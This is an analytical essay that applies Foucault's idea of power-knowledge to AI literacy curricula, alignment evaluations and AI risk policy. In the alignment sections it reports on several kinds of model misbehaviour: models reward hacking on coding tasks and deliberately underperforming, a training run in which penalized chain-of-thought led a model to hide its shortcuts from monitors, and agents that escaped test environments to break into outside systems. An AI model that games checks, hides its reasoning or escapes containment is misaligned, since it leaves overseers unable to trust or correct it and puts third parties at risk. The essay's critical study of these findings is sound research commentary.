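Much of this is plausible, but almost no evidence could have shown the central claim to be false, because it relies on the premise that "all knowledge systems are selective, and selectivity is always a form of power". A model trained on equal amounts of text from every language would still be selective, and so is a birdwatcher who records swallows but not gulls. If selectivity counts as power in both cases, calling language models an apparatus of power-knowledge tells us very little about them.

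Lund and Teel's paper does make one claim that evidence could have contradicted. They examined four frameworks for teaching AI literacy, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They report that none deals substantively with the politics of training data or with taking part in governance. But they note that UNESCO calls students "co-creators" and that Penn State pays explicit attention to equity, labour and democracy. They treat these as variations within the pattern and don't say how much coverage would have counted as a counterexample. They also don't explain how they chose the four frameworks.

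They also claim that leaving out such questions reflects the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, and that these institutions are typically the ones that create AI systems. Their own examples don't fit this well, since none of the four frameworks comes from an AI company. The frameworks' writers may have thought that beginners needed practical skills first. To test the claim, someone could compare frameworks written with and without AI companies' money, as the papers in the Cochrane review did with drug trials.

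Even a clear difference would be evidence of a sponsorship effect rather than power-knowledge. The courses themselves would be a better place to look for power-knowledge. If employers began to require a certificate in AI literacy, schools would have to test and rank people for it, and they could use the scores to revise the course. That would be an examination in Foucault's sense. It could happen with the course that Lund and Teel recommend as easily as with the ones they criticize.

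## Alignment research: testing and training models

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as intended and test whether they do. The tests, called evaluations, are much like Foucault's examination, and developers control a model far more closely than a teacher controls a pupil. Whether this makes alignment research a case of power-knowledge depends largely on whether anyone can have power over a model in Foucault's sense.

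### A model's examination

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model cheats at programming. Testers give it a hundred tasks in which a program could pass the automatic checks without solving the problem, for instance by printing the expected answer. They save everything the model writes and count the tasks on which it takes this shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. If it cheats more often than the previous model did, the developer may train it further or restrict its use, then test it again. The testers have watched, tested, recorded and ranked the model, and the developer has used their record to decide how to treat it.

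Developers organize their published assessments in much the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), on whether the model has reached a "critical capability level" (a threshold for dangerous abilities), and on safeguards against misuse. The model card is the closest equivalent to a pupil's entry in the register. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a dated summary of how the company designed and evaluated each model.

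The norm works differently for models, however. The boy in the imaginary school was in trouble if he wrote badly, whereas a model that does too well in a test of weapons knowledge may face restrictions. Pupils seldom gain anything by hiding what they can do, but a model might, and Google's report has a section on deliberate underperformance.

Testers also rank models against one another. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported on a comparison in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. Foucault would have recognized the inference in the title. Testers take harmless cheating on a practice exercise as a sign of what the model might do when more is at stake, just as prison staff took a theft as a sign of a criminal character. The inference may well be sound, but it needs its own evidence, such as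 a finding that the models that cheat most on small tasks also cheat most on important ones.

Foucault thought that a science of teaching began when teachers could compare the results of many examinations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts something similar for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some of a model's outputs so that it produces more like them. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope this will let developers deal with the cause of a bad trait instead of correcting it afterwards.

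Testers can give the same model the same task a thousand times, changing a single word, without the model retaining any memory of earlier attempts. Teachers can't do this with students. This makes some knowledge of models more reliable than comparable knowledge of people. It also suggests that developers' control over models may be too complete to count as power in Foucault's sense.

### Whether anyone has power over a model

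In 1982, Foucault defined power as a relation between people who could act otherwise, and he classed control over things as capacity. Retraining a model means changing the numbers that determine its output, which seems to be capacity, like adjusting a thermostat. The "rewards" and "penalties" used in training are quantities in a calculation that alters the model, and they don't have to tempt or frighten it to work. Foucault held that a slave in chains is not in a power relation because the slave can do nothing, and a model has even less say in whether it is retrained.

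A finished model is harder to compare to a thermostat. Given an instruction, it may comply, refuse, or find a shortcut that earns the same score, and its developers often can't predict which. They try to steer it with further instructions and warnings, which comes close to acting upon possible actions. If Paul Patton is right that a being can have the freedom Foucault requires without having formed itself, being made by a company doesn't exclude the model from power relations.

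But a die can also land in more than one way, and nobody has power over it. The unchained slave differs from the die because he takes account of the master's orders when he decides what to do, and the master has to allow for this. A horse is an intermediate case. It can refuse a fence and it learns which riders will insist, so a rider who ignores its habits is likely to fall off. Anyone who says that riders have power over horses has some reason to say that people have power over a model that behaves differently under supervision. But those who think power requires a subject with purposes of its own will first want evidence that the model has some. Foucault's definition doesn't settle which view is right, because he was writing about people.

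If models are things, the people governed are the raters, users and researchers around them. Developers often train models on the judgements of raters paid to say which of two answers is better. A company might give its raters a rulebook, compare each rater's choices with those of the others, and stop sending work to anyone who disagreed too often. It would then be examining the raters much as the Brothers examined their pupils, and the model would be trained on the choices of those who passed.

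Users and researchers can also act otherwise. A user who meets a refusal can give up, rephrase the request or try another company's model. Google's report covers monitoring after release, enforcement against accounts and a trusted-access programme. Outside researchers need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and may hesitate to publish something that would end that access.

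This view has the advantage of requiring no theory of machine minds. It treats the model as Joseph Rouse's critics might treat the enzyme in his laboratory, as something people control while they exercise power over one another. But it weakens the parallel with Foucault's examination, in which the pupil was both examined and governed. If models are things, developers examine them to govern somebody else, or perhaps nobody.

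### Alignment as pastoral power

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), the Japanese forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui applies Foucault to the models themselves. He argues that alignment is a form of pastoral power, Foucault's term for the rule a priest exercises by caring for each person and knowing their inner life. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by a treatment. Fukui had treated sex offenders who could explain exactly why their actions were wrong while the patterns behind those actions stayed the same, and he thinks alignment produces a similar gap in models.

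Fukui's main example is Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles. He compares the self-criticism to exhaustive confession and the resulting disposition to a monk's obedience.

To test this, Fukui put four AI agents in a simulated research institute for seven days. On each turn, an agent could speak to everyone, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. The topics became more and more uncomfortable, and on the last day the group voted on whether to expel a member. He ran the simulation 262 times, usually ten times for each combination of conditions.

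In 141 runs he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, in Japanese and English. In some of these runs he blocked one agent's remarks about sex, and the other agents saw either a marker in place of each blocked remark or nothing. In others he privately told one agent to keep quiet about sex, or did not interfere. In the remaining 121 runs he used only Llama 3.3 70B and varied the system prompt. The agents had either no system prompt, Meta's standard safety prompt, or that prompt with six added principles and an instruction to check every output against them.

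Fukui measured the results with two indices:

Collective pathology = z(monologue) + z(sexual) − z(protective)

Dissociation = z(monologue) + z(protective) − z(sexual)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. "Monologue" is the share of turns an agent spent on private monologue, and the other two terms come from counts of sexual and protective keywords.

Collective pathology was higher under invisible than under visible censorship in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. The largest difference from the uncensored runs was for Claude in Japanese, at 1.98 standard deviations. It was the only one of eight such comparisons that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o and Grok-2 in Japanese instead scored higher with no censorship. Dissociation rose by 1.20 to 4.24 standard deviations from the lightest instructions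 to the heaviest.

The second result is less alarming than it sounds because of how the scores are calculated. Suppose a safety prompt works perfectly, raising protective language by one standard deviation and lowering sexual language by one, with no change in monologue. The pathology score falls by 2, but the dissociation score rises by 2, so the prompt would seem to have damaged the agents even though it worked as intended. The two scores always add up to twice the monologue score, so any prompt that leads agents to write more monologue must raise at least one of them.

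Private monologue also increased, but the heaviest instructions told the agents to check themselves, so the increase may only show that they obeyed. In an early sample, Fukui found that 67% of monologues under these instructions expressed conflict with what the agent had just said in public, compared with none under the lightest instructions. This is better evidence of a gap between private and public speech, though it comes from five runs and relies mostly on one person's coding of the monologues.

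The censorship result is weaker than it looks. Seven out of eight would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time if the eight comparisons were independent. But in the censored runs, all four models shared the same conversations, so one unusual conversation could affect all of them. The uncensored groups were four copies of a single model, so it is hard to separate the effect of censorship from the effect of mixing models.

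Fukui also predicted that outside censorship would stop mattering once agents had absorbed their constraints. Under the heaviest instructions, he found no significant difference between censored and uncensored runs, which he counted as confirmation. But with about ten runs in each group, he could easily have missed a real difference.

### Alignment as a security apparatus

In a longer paper from the same month, Fukui (2026) draws on Foucault's concept of the apparatus of security. The paper has circulated both as *Alignment Backfire* and under the other paper's main title. Law forbids an act and discipline corrects the person, but under security, authorities accept that some harm will occur and manage how much occurs across a population, as a health ministry does with influenza. Fukui claims that alignment moves risk from places where evaluators look to places where they don't, and so creates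 an official picture of AI as safe.

This time, ten agents lived in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the script introduced sexual coercion, punishment for those who resisted, and enforced silence. Some or all of the agents received a short safety prompt, always in English, with instructions to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The four studies comprised 1,584 simulations.

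| Study | Runs | Languages | What Fukui varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | English and Japanese | Share of agents with the safety prompt, from none to all | Pathology fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese |
| 2 | 1,174 | 16 | The same share | Dissociation rose in 15 languages; pathology at first rose in eight and fell in eight |
| 3 | 180 | English and Japanese | An added instruction to address individuals by name | Dissociation reached its highest level in any of the studies |
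| 4 | 80 | English and Japanese | The model: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B | The English benefit appeared in all three models, but the Japanese harm depended on the model |

Fukui explains the Japanese reversal by the kind of protective remarks the agents made. About 89% of these remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, such as "let's all protect each other", compared with 41% in English. Such appeals don't confront the person doing the harm. But the Japanese figure was the same with and without the safety prompt, so the prompt did not create the habit.

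Other figures suggest that the prompt helped in Japanese too. When the authority figure imposed silence, Japanese agents refused in 74% of responses if all of them had the prompt, and in 52% if none did. At the point of forced intimacy, fully prompted Japanese agents refused twice as often as fully prompted English ones (74% against 37%). Fukui replies that the Japanese refusals were collective and named nobody, but it is still odd to describe a group as more pathological when it refuses more often.

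The difference between the eight languages with rising pathology and the eight with falling pathology came almost entirely from monologue. Changes in sexual and protective language did not differ significantly between the two groups. In these studies, Fukui's program identified monologue by searching for brackets and asterisks, so part of what he calls pathology may be differences in how a model formats text across languages.

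Fukui had also grouped the languages by the direction of their first results, which guaranteed an initial difference between the groups. When he added runs in which only some agents had the prompt, pathology did not reliably rise in the group where it was expected to. He describes all four studies as preregistered in his abstract, but he had registered no plan for the one that found the Japanese reversal.

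### What Fukui's experiments support

Neither paper contains an experiment on training. Fukui changed the instructions given to models that companies had already trained, as he acknowledges, so his results can't show that training harms models. They do give developers a reason to test safety prompts in groups of agents and in more than one language, whether or not they accept Foucault's thesis.

The case for the Foucauldian interpretation is much weaker. Agents that could see someone was censoring the conversation had a warning to be careful, and agents that saw nothing did not. This would explain Fukui's main result on censorship without appealing to pastoral power. A better test would compare two prompts with the same rules and length, one written as a command and the other as care for the agent's character, because that is the difference Foucault draws between law and pastoral power. Fukui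 also uses pastoral power in one paper and security in the other to explain scores on the same two indices. If either concept could explain the scores, they don't support one over the other.

The experiments also do not vary who has power over whom, since the same researcher chose the conditions for every run. Fukui accepts that the agents lack motives and continuity over time, but answers that he is comparing the structure of constraints, not what it is like to live under them. That is a reasonable way to use a simulation, but confession in Foucault's account changes how people understand themselves, and a comparison of structures alone leaves this out.

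### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

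The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% *more* common. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible in training, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in how often it mentioned them.

The 61% figure refers to terms related to hacking, not to shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by 26%, to 126, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the terms would have wrongly thought that the problem was disappearing.

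The juridical model predicts this result very well. Forbidding talk of an act reduces the talk, but the act continues. In Foucault's history of sex, prohibitions came with more questions and fuller records, whereas Google's penalty made the record worse. The AI model need not have meant to hide anything, since training makes penalized text less likely and can leave a rewarded shortcut in place.

Google did learn something from the accident, as a defender of Foucault could point out, but its researchers learned it by inspecting the solutions and comparing training runs, and the penalty had only made that work more necessary. Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning is a better example of productive power. The company cites the accident as a reason for this policy, which gives up a prohibition to protect a source of knowledge. Similarly, a priest who reported penitents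 to the police would soon hear fewer confessions. If models are things, though, the policy is only good instrument design, because it avoids distorting the measurement.

Similar accidents happened at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. Redwood warns that developers could miss bad behaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could also inherit the problem if they learn from the reasoning of earlier ones. A misleading entry in the school register could do similar damage if next year's teacher relied on it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's published claims about risk did not depend much on written reasoning, so the accidents undermine those claims less than they otherwise would.

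### Models that mention the test

People often behave differently when they know that somebody is assessing them, and models may too. Model outputs sometimes mention that the model may be in a test, and Google's report covers such "evaluation awareness" in the same section as deliberate underperformance. But a model can produce such a remark and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising a possible test changes a model's behaviour, testers need to compare how it handles the same tasks with and without the clues that suggest a test.

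Even a clear difference would not amount to looping, in which people change in response to a classification and experts then have to revise it. Drivers who slow down for a speed camera are reacting to the camera, whether or not they know how psychologists classify people who speed. Similarly, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is reacting to the test. This makes the results less reliable, but it doesn't require the testers to revise their concept of cheating.

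Looping could happen from one model to the next. Researchers publish descriptions of how models cheat, and developers include these descriptions in the training data for later models. If the later models then cheat in new ways or less often, testers have to change their account of what cheating looks like. This would still be looping even though the later models are different systems, because the later patients in Ian Hacking's example of multiple personality were often different people too.

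Developers could test whether descriptions change their subjects much better than psychiatrists ever could. They could train two models on the same text, except that only one set would include descriptions of models that cheat, and compare their behavior. A difference would show that the descriptions had changed the model, but not that the model had come to think of itself differently, which was central to Hacking's account of people.

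### Applying the three-part test

The test has three parts, which are that power leads to knowledge, that this knowledge leads to new power, and that the new power leads to further knowledge. How many of these parts alignment research meets depends on whether we look at models or at people.

If control over a model counts as power, the Google case meets the first part, because extending the penalty to written reasoning reduced what developers could learn from it. The second part is doubtful. Google could already choose not to penalize a model's reasoning, so the finding supported a policy without making a new kind of control possible. Apollo's measurements might make one possible by showing developers which part of training to change. The third part is the easiest to meet, since developers test a model again after retraining it and so produce new records. Alignment research therefore has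 a working cycle of testing and treatment, but if models are things, so does an engineer who tests and adjusts a turbine.

Applied to people, the first part is plausible, because a company that runs a chatbot can study conversations that outsiders never see. The second part needs evidence that a test result let the company act on its users in a way it could not before. Google reports on both its tests and its enforcement against accounts, but this doesn't show that the tests made the enforcement possible, especially as companies can close accounts without any research. The third part would hold only if records from the restricted accounts led to better tests.

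Internal documents could settle the matter. They might show that testers found an unexpected way to get a model to help with a poison, that the company could then identify users who were trying it, and that those users' conversations gave the testers new questions for the next model. That would meet all three parts, whether or not a model can be free.

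## AI risk expertise: who is heard and what their findings authorize

AI risk expertise is the recognized competence to assess the dangers of AI. It depends heavily on developers' permission, because they decide who can test unreleased models or see how customers use their models.

### Access, computing and money

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a university cryptographer could in principle have found them too, but would not have had access to those models. The companies' control over their models therefore affected who made the discovery.

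Researchers without such access often study models that anyone can download. Their results are easier to check but may not apply to the strongest models. Testing a large model thousands of times also takes a lot of computing power, which few universities can afford.

Funders influence which questions people work on. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes this influence in a community that drew on research into human extinction and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Members recruited and taught one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations. Ahmed and colleagues argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A prize,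 for example, pays people to work on a question the sponsor chose and can bring the winners to employers' attention.

This resembles Foucault's circular process, but many professions would fit the description. Economists also advise students, award prizes and place graduates in ministries. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the AI safety community was unusually closed.

The study is now partly out of date, because some members of this community have since gained official positions. In November 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, chaired the Scientific Panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Act's Advisory Forum is more mixed, with one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and another from a Portuguese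 analytics company.

The subject of a warning also affects who listens. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Trump has dismissed the existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Yet his administration took reports about encryption from the companies seriously enough to ask those companies to stop work.

### Two fields that seldom write together

Critics of AI safety research often say that it diverts money and attention from harms people are suffering now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. It comes mostly from AI ethics, a field that studies problems like biased hiring software and who should answer for it. Safety researchers are more concerned with deceptive models and losing control of AI. The opposite complaint, the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers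 ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to change.

To measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

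They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and calculated *homophily*, the share of collaborations between people in the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a collaboration between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, a homophily of 73.5% implies about 277 within safety, and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics. The overall figure is then:

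(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 = 83.1%

This calculation works only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. But of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had more than one paper, 2,328 (51%) were "mixed", because their papers had used keywords from both fields. The calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned them to one side, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of all researchers keep to their own field.

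The divide is still real. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen one another at random, homophily would have been about 51%. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels and rewired the network to check that chance could not explain their result. The connections between the fields depend on few people. Only 5% of the papers supply more than 85% of these connections, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily to 90.7%.

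None of this shows that power caused the separation. Heart surgeons and kidney specialists seldom write together either, because they know different things. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not who paid for the research or whom governments consulted. The two fields produced almost the same number of papers at these conferences, which gives little support to the idea that safety has crowded out ethics. It may have done so in ministries or in companies' own reports, which the study didn't cover.

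This evidence is only correlational. A better test would need a change in funding or access that reached some researchers before others, as access to the Census Bureau's data centres did among economists.

### What the experts had heard of

Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.

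Field asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for three of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

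The groups agree more than the first two rows suggest, since even the industry respondents mostly thought that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks. The safety column appears to cover only seven researchers, because its averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

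The respondents who worried least also knew the fewest safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But while reading the arguments may have made people worry, those who were already worried may have been more likely to read them. Someone who finds the arguments weak is also unlikely to join a safety fellowship.

Field's questions test knowledge of one community's vocabulary. A researcher who has studied biased credit scoring for ten years could do badly on them and still know a great deal about how AI harms people. A ministry that used such a test to choose its advisers would mostly select people who already shared the community's concerns. Field does not propose this, and also reports that safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

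### What a finding authorizes

Many AI companies have thresholds like Google's critical capability levels. If testers find that a model has reached one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

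The threshold gave Anthropic no new power over its customers, because the company could already refuse any request. It may have mattered more inside the company, where a tester who could once only advise against a launch can now point to a published rule, and executives who want to ignore that rule have to explain why. Internal records could show whether this has delayed any launches. But Anthropic also writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, so it can change the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

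Under the AI Act, a finding can have legal force. The Scientific Panel may send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Since 2 August 2026, those powers have included evaluating a model, restricting its sale and fining its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

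This is constitutive dependence, as with the judge's sentence, because the same warning from a blogger would not be a qualified alert. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can open an investigation without one, so the panel's knowledge is only one basis for using this power.

### Registering or licensing the evaluators

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress. The bill raised the question of who should be allowed to declare a model dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would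 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill required evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. Registration only puts an evaluator on a list, whereas a licensed evaluator must meet a standard and can lose the licence for poor work. The bill let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rules out bribes, but if companies also choose their evaluators, they could still pick those whose honest methods tend to give reassuring answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues described the same problem in research on social media.

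Licensing would make this harder, but it would give whoever issues the licences control over who can officially report a danger. A government could refuse to license its critics. A strict standard could also leave the work to a few firms that already have close ties to the companies. Registering evaluators instead, making their reports public and barring companies from choosing their own evaluators might avoid the worst of these problems, though someone would still have to assign the evaluators.

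The definition of risk may matter as much as the licence. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is helping swindlers take $500 each from a million people. The $500 million loss is under the threshold, and fraud is not one of the three listed dangers, so the evaluator has nothing to report to the Commerce Department. Biased hiring software would not count either. Roytburg and Miller say that policy frameworks increasingly reproduce the divide between safety and ethics, and this draft fits their description well.

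The EU is going further towards assessing the evaluators themselves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their skills and on their freedom from the managerial, financial or operational influence of the companies they assess. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for such models, discussed the plan with 19 organizations in July 2026. It had selected participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so people who already did this work helped to shape the standard for it. That is sensible because they know the most about the work, but the standard may be modeled on existing firms and so be harder for newcomers to meet.

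### The agents that escaped

Two sets of events in 2026 look like loops between power and knowledge. The first began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had, during a test, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

A few weeks later, the Commission used its new powers for the first time and demanded information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported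 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Power clearly affected what people could know. Hugging Face might have noticed the break-in by itself, but only OpenAI had the records of how it had set up the test. The Commission then used its legal powers to obtain information that had not been disclosed voluntarily.

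The evidence that this knowledge created new power is much weaker. The EU set the starting date for the Commission's powers when it adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years before any agent escaped. The disclosures gave the Commission a reason to use a power it was about to have anyway. It might have sent its August requests without the disclosures, especially as some were about copyright. The later questions about the break-ins are better evidence of influence, since nobody would have asked them if the break-ins had remained secret.

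The danger was also real, which explains much of what followed. Outside organizations had been attacked, and a regulator that ignored this would have been failing at its job, so we don't need a theory of power-knowledge to explain why officials would investigate.

The case could still become a loop of power and knowledge. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers something that happened during a test. If the Commission uses the companies' replies to establish that internal tests are covered, it will gain power over laboratories that it did not clearly have before. Inspecting those laboratories would then produce further knowledge. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also cited the escapes when arguing for international action on AI safety, and the EU backs a proposal for a body to monitor it, which would be a new power if it were created.

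### The weaknesses in encryption

The cryptography case comes closer to a loop. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told two US government bodies that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The administration then asked the companies to pause the work.

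Accounts of what happened next differ. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement of 5 December mentions restricted access and tighter security but no pause. It also endorses the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

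The Reuters sources also said the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which researchers in AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The companies' control over unreleased models led to the discoveries, which is good evidence for the first part of the test. For the second, the NSA exercised power over what researchers did next when it asked the companies to stop the work. The request depended on the companies' reports, because the agency could hardly have made it without knowing about the work. But the NSA may not have gained a *new* power. VandeHei reports that it already scrutinized unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several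 of them. If it could do that before the discoveries, they only gave it another occasion to use its influence.

A rule on clearances or first looks would be stronger evidence. Security clearances usually apply to people doing sensitive work for the government, and the US has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The nearest precedent is the government's attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption, which eventually failed.

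The third part of the test has had mixed results so far. A pause stops research, so it reduces knowledge, as the juridical model would predict. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and the other said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A first-look rule would instead give the NSA a steady supply of findings from several competing companies, which it could use to decide what to ask for next. This would resemble the French system, in which officials' standing duty to report gave the ministry its statistics.

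Outsiders will have difficulty testing any of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. This secrecy may be justified, since publishing an attack helps attackers, but it means the evidence for the loop comes mostly from unnamed people with their own interests in the dispute.

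The real-danger explanation is strong here too, because a weakness in a code is a mathematical fact that would worry any government relying on the code. But a danger doesn't determine the response to it. The government could have paid more cryptographers to look for weaknesses instead of asking the companies to stop. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, thinks the proposed rules will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, and neither of them doubted that the weaknesses mattered.

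The case also shows how pure mathematics, such as number theory, can become the basis of power over other mathematicians once a state or company depends on a problem being hard. Number theory had no such effect before anyone used it in codes, so Foucault's universal claim still fails.

### Whether risk expertise serves its sponsors

Some critics argue that experts funded by AI companies produce the warnings that suit those companies. A warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is. Such a warning can support rules that established companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

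Anthropic's bill gave these critics a concrete example. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and that it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), only a federal judge could halt a model under the draft, and some state laws would no longer apply. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said they followed a framework it had advocated since June. After the criticism, it agreed to rewrite the part about state laws.

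This shows that a company used its standing as a safety expert to try to influence the law, but not that its research was biased. A chemist can report honestly that a solvent is poisonous and then lobby for a weak rule on solvents. Some of the bill's strongest critics were AI safety advocates, so people in the field do not simply say what companies want to hear.

Some findings have also hurt the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic may face large fines over incidents they disclosed. The cryptographic discoveries led to a pause in research, and both companies are now moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. If companies funded research only to get convenient results, we would expect them to have said less about these findings.

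This reply only partly succeeds. The victims of a break-in might have reported it themselves, so disclosing it first may have been prudent. A pause that affects the three leading American companies equally also harms each of them less than pausing alone would. And outsiders can count only the damaging findings that companies published, not those they withheld.

Medical researchers solved a similar problem by comparing differently sponsored trials of the same drugs. A comparable study of AI risk would require letting independent teams run the same tests on the same unreleased models. Until that happens, the evidence of a sponsorship effect in AI risk research consists mostly of motives and individual examples, which is much less than Cochrane had for drugs.

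### What independent checking would change

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety researchers have to show that something will not happen, even when a user or the system itself tries to cause it. A model that behaves well in 999 of 1,000 tests has an excellent average, but the one failure may be what matters. A safety claim therefore needs stronger evidence than a high score, and people other than its author should be able to examine that evidence.

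In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for good practice. Nine substantively discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common.

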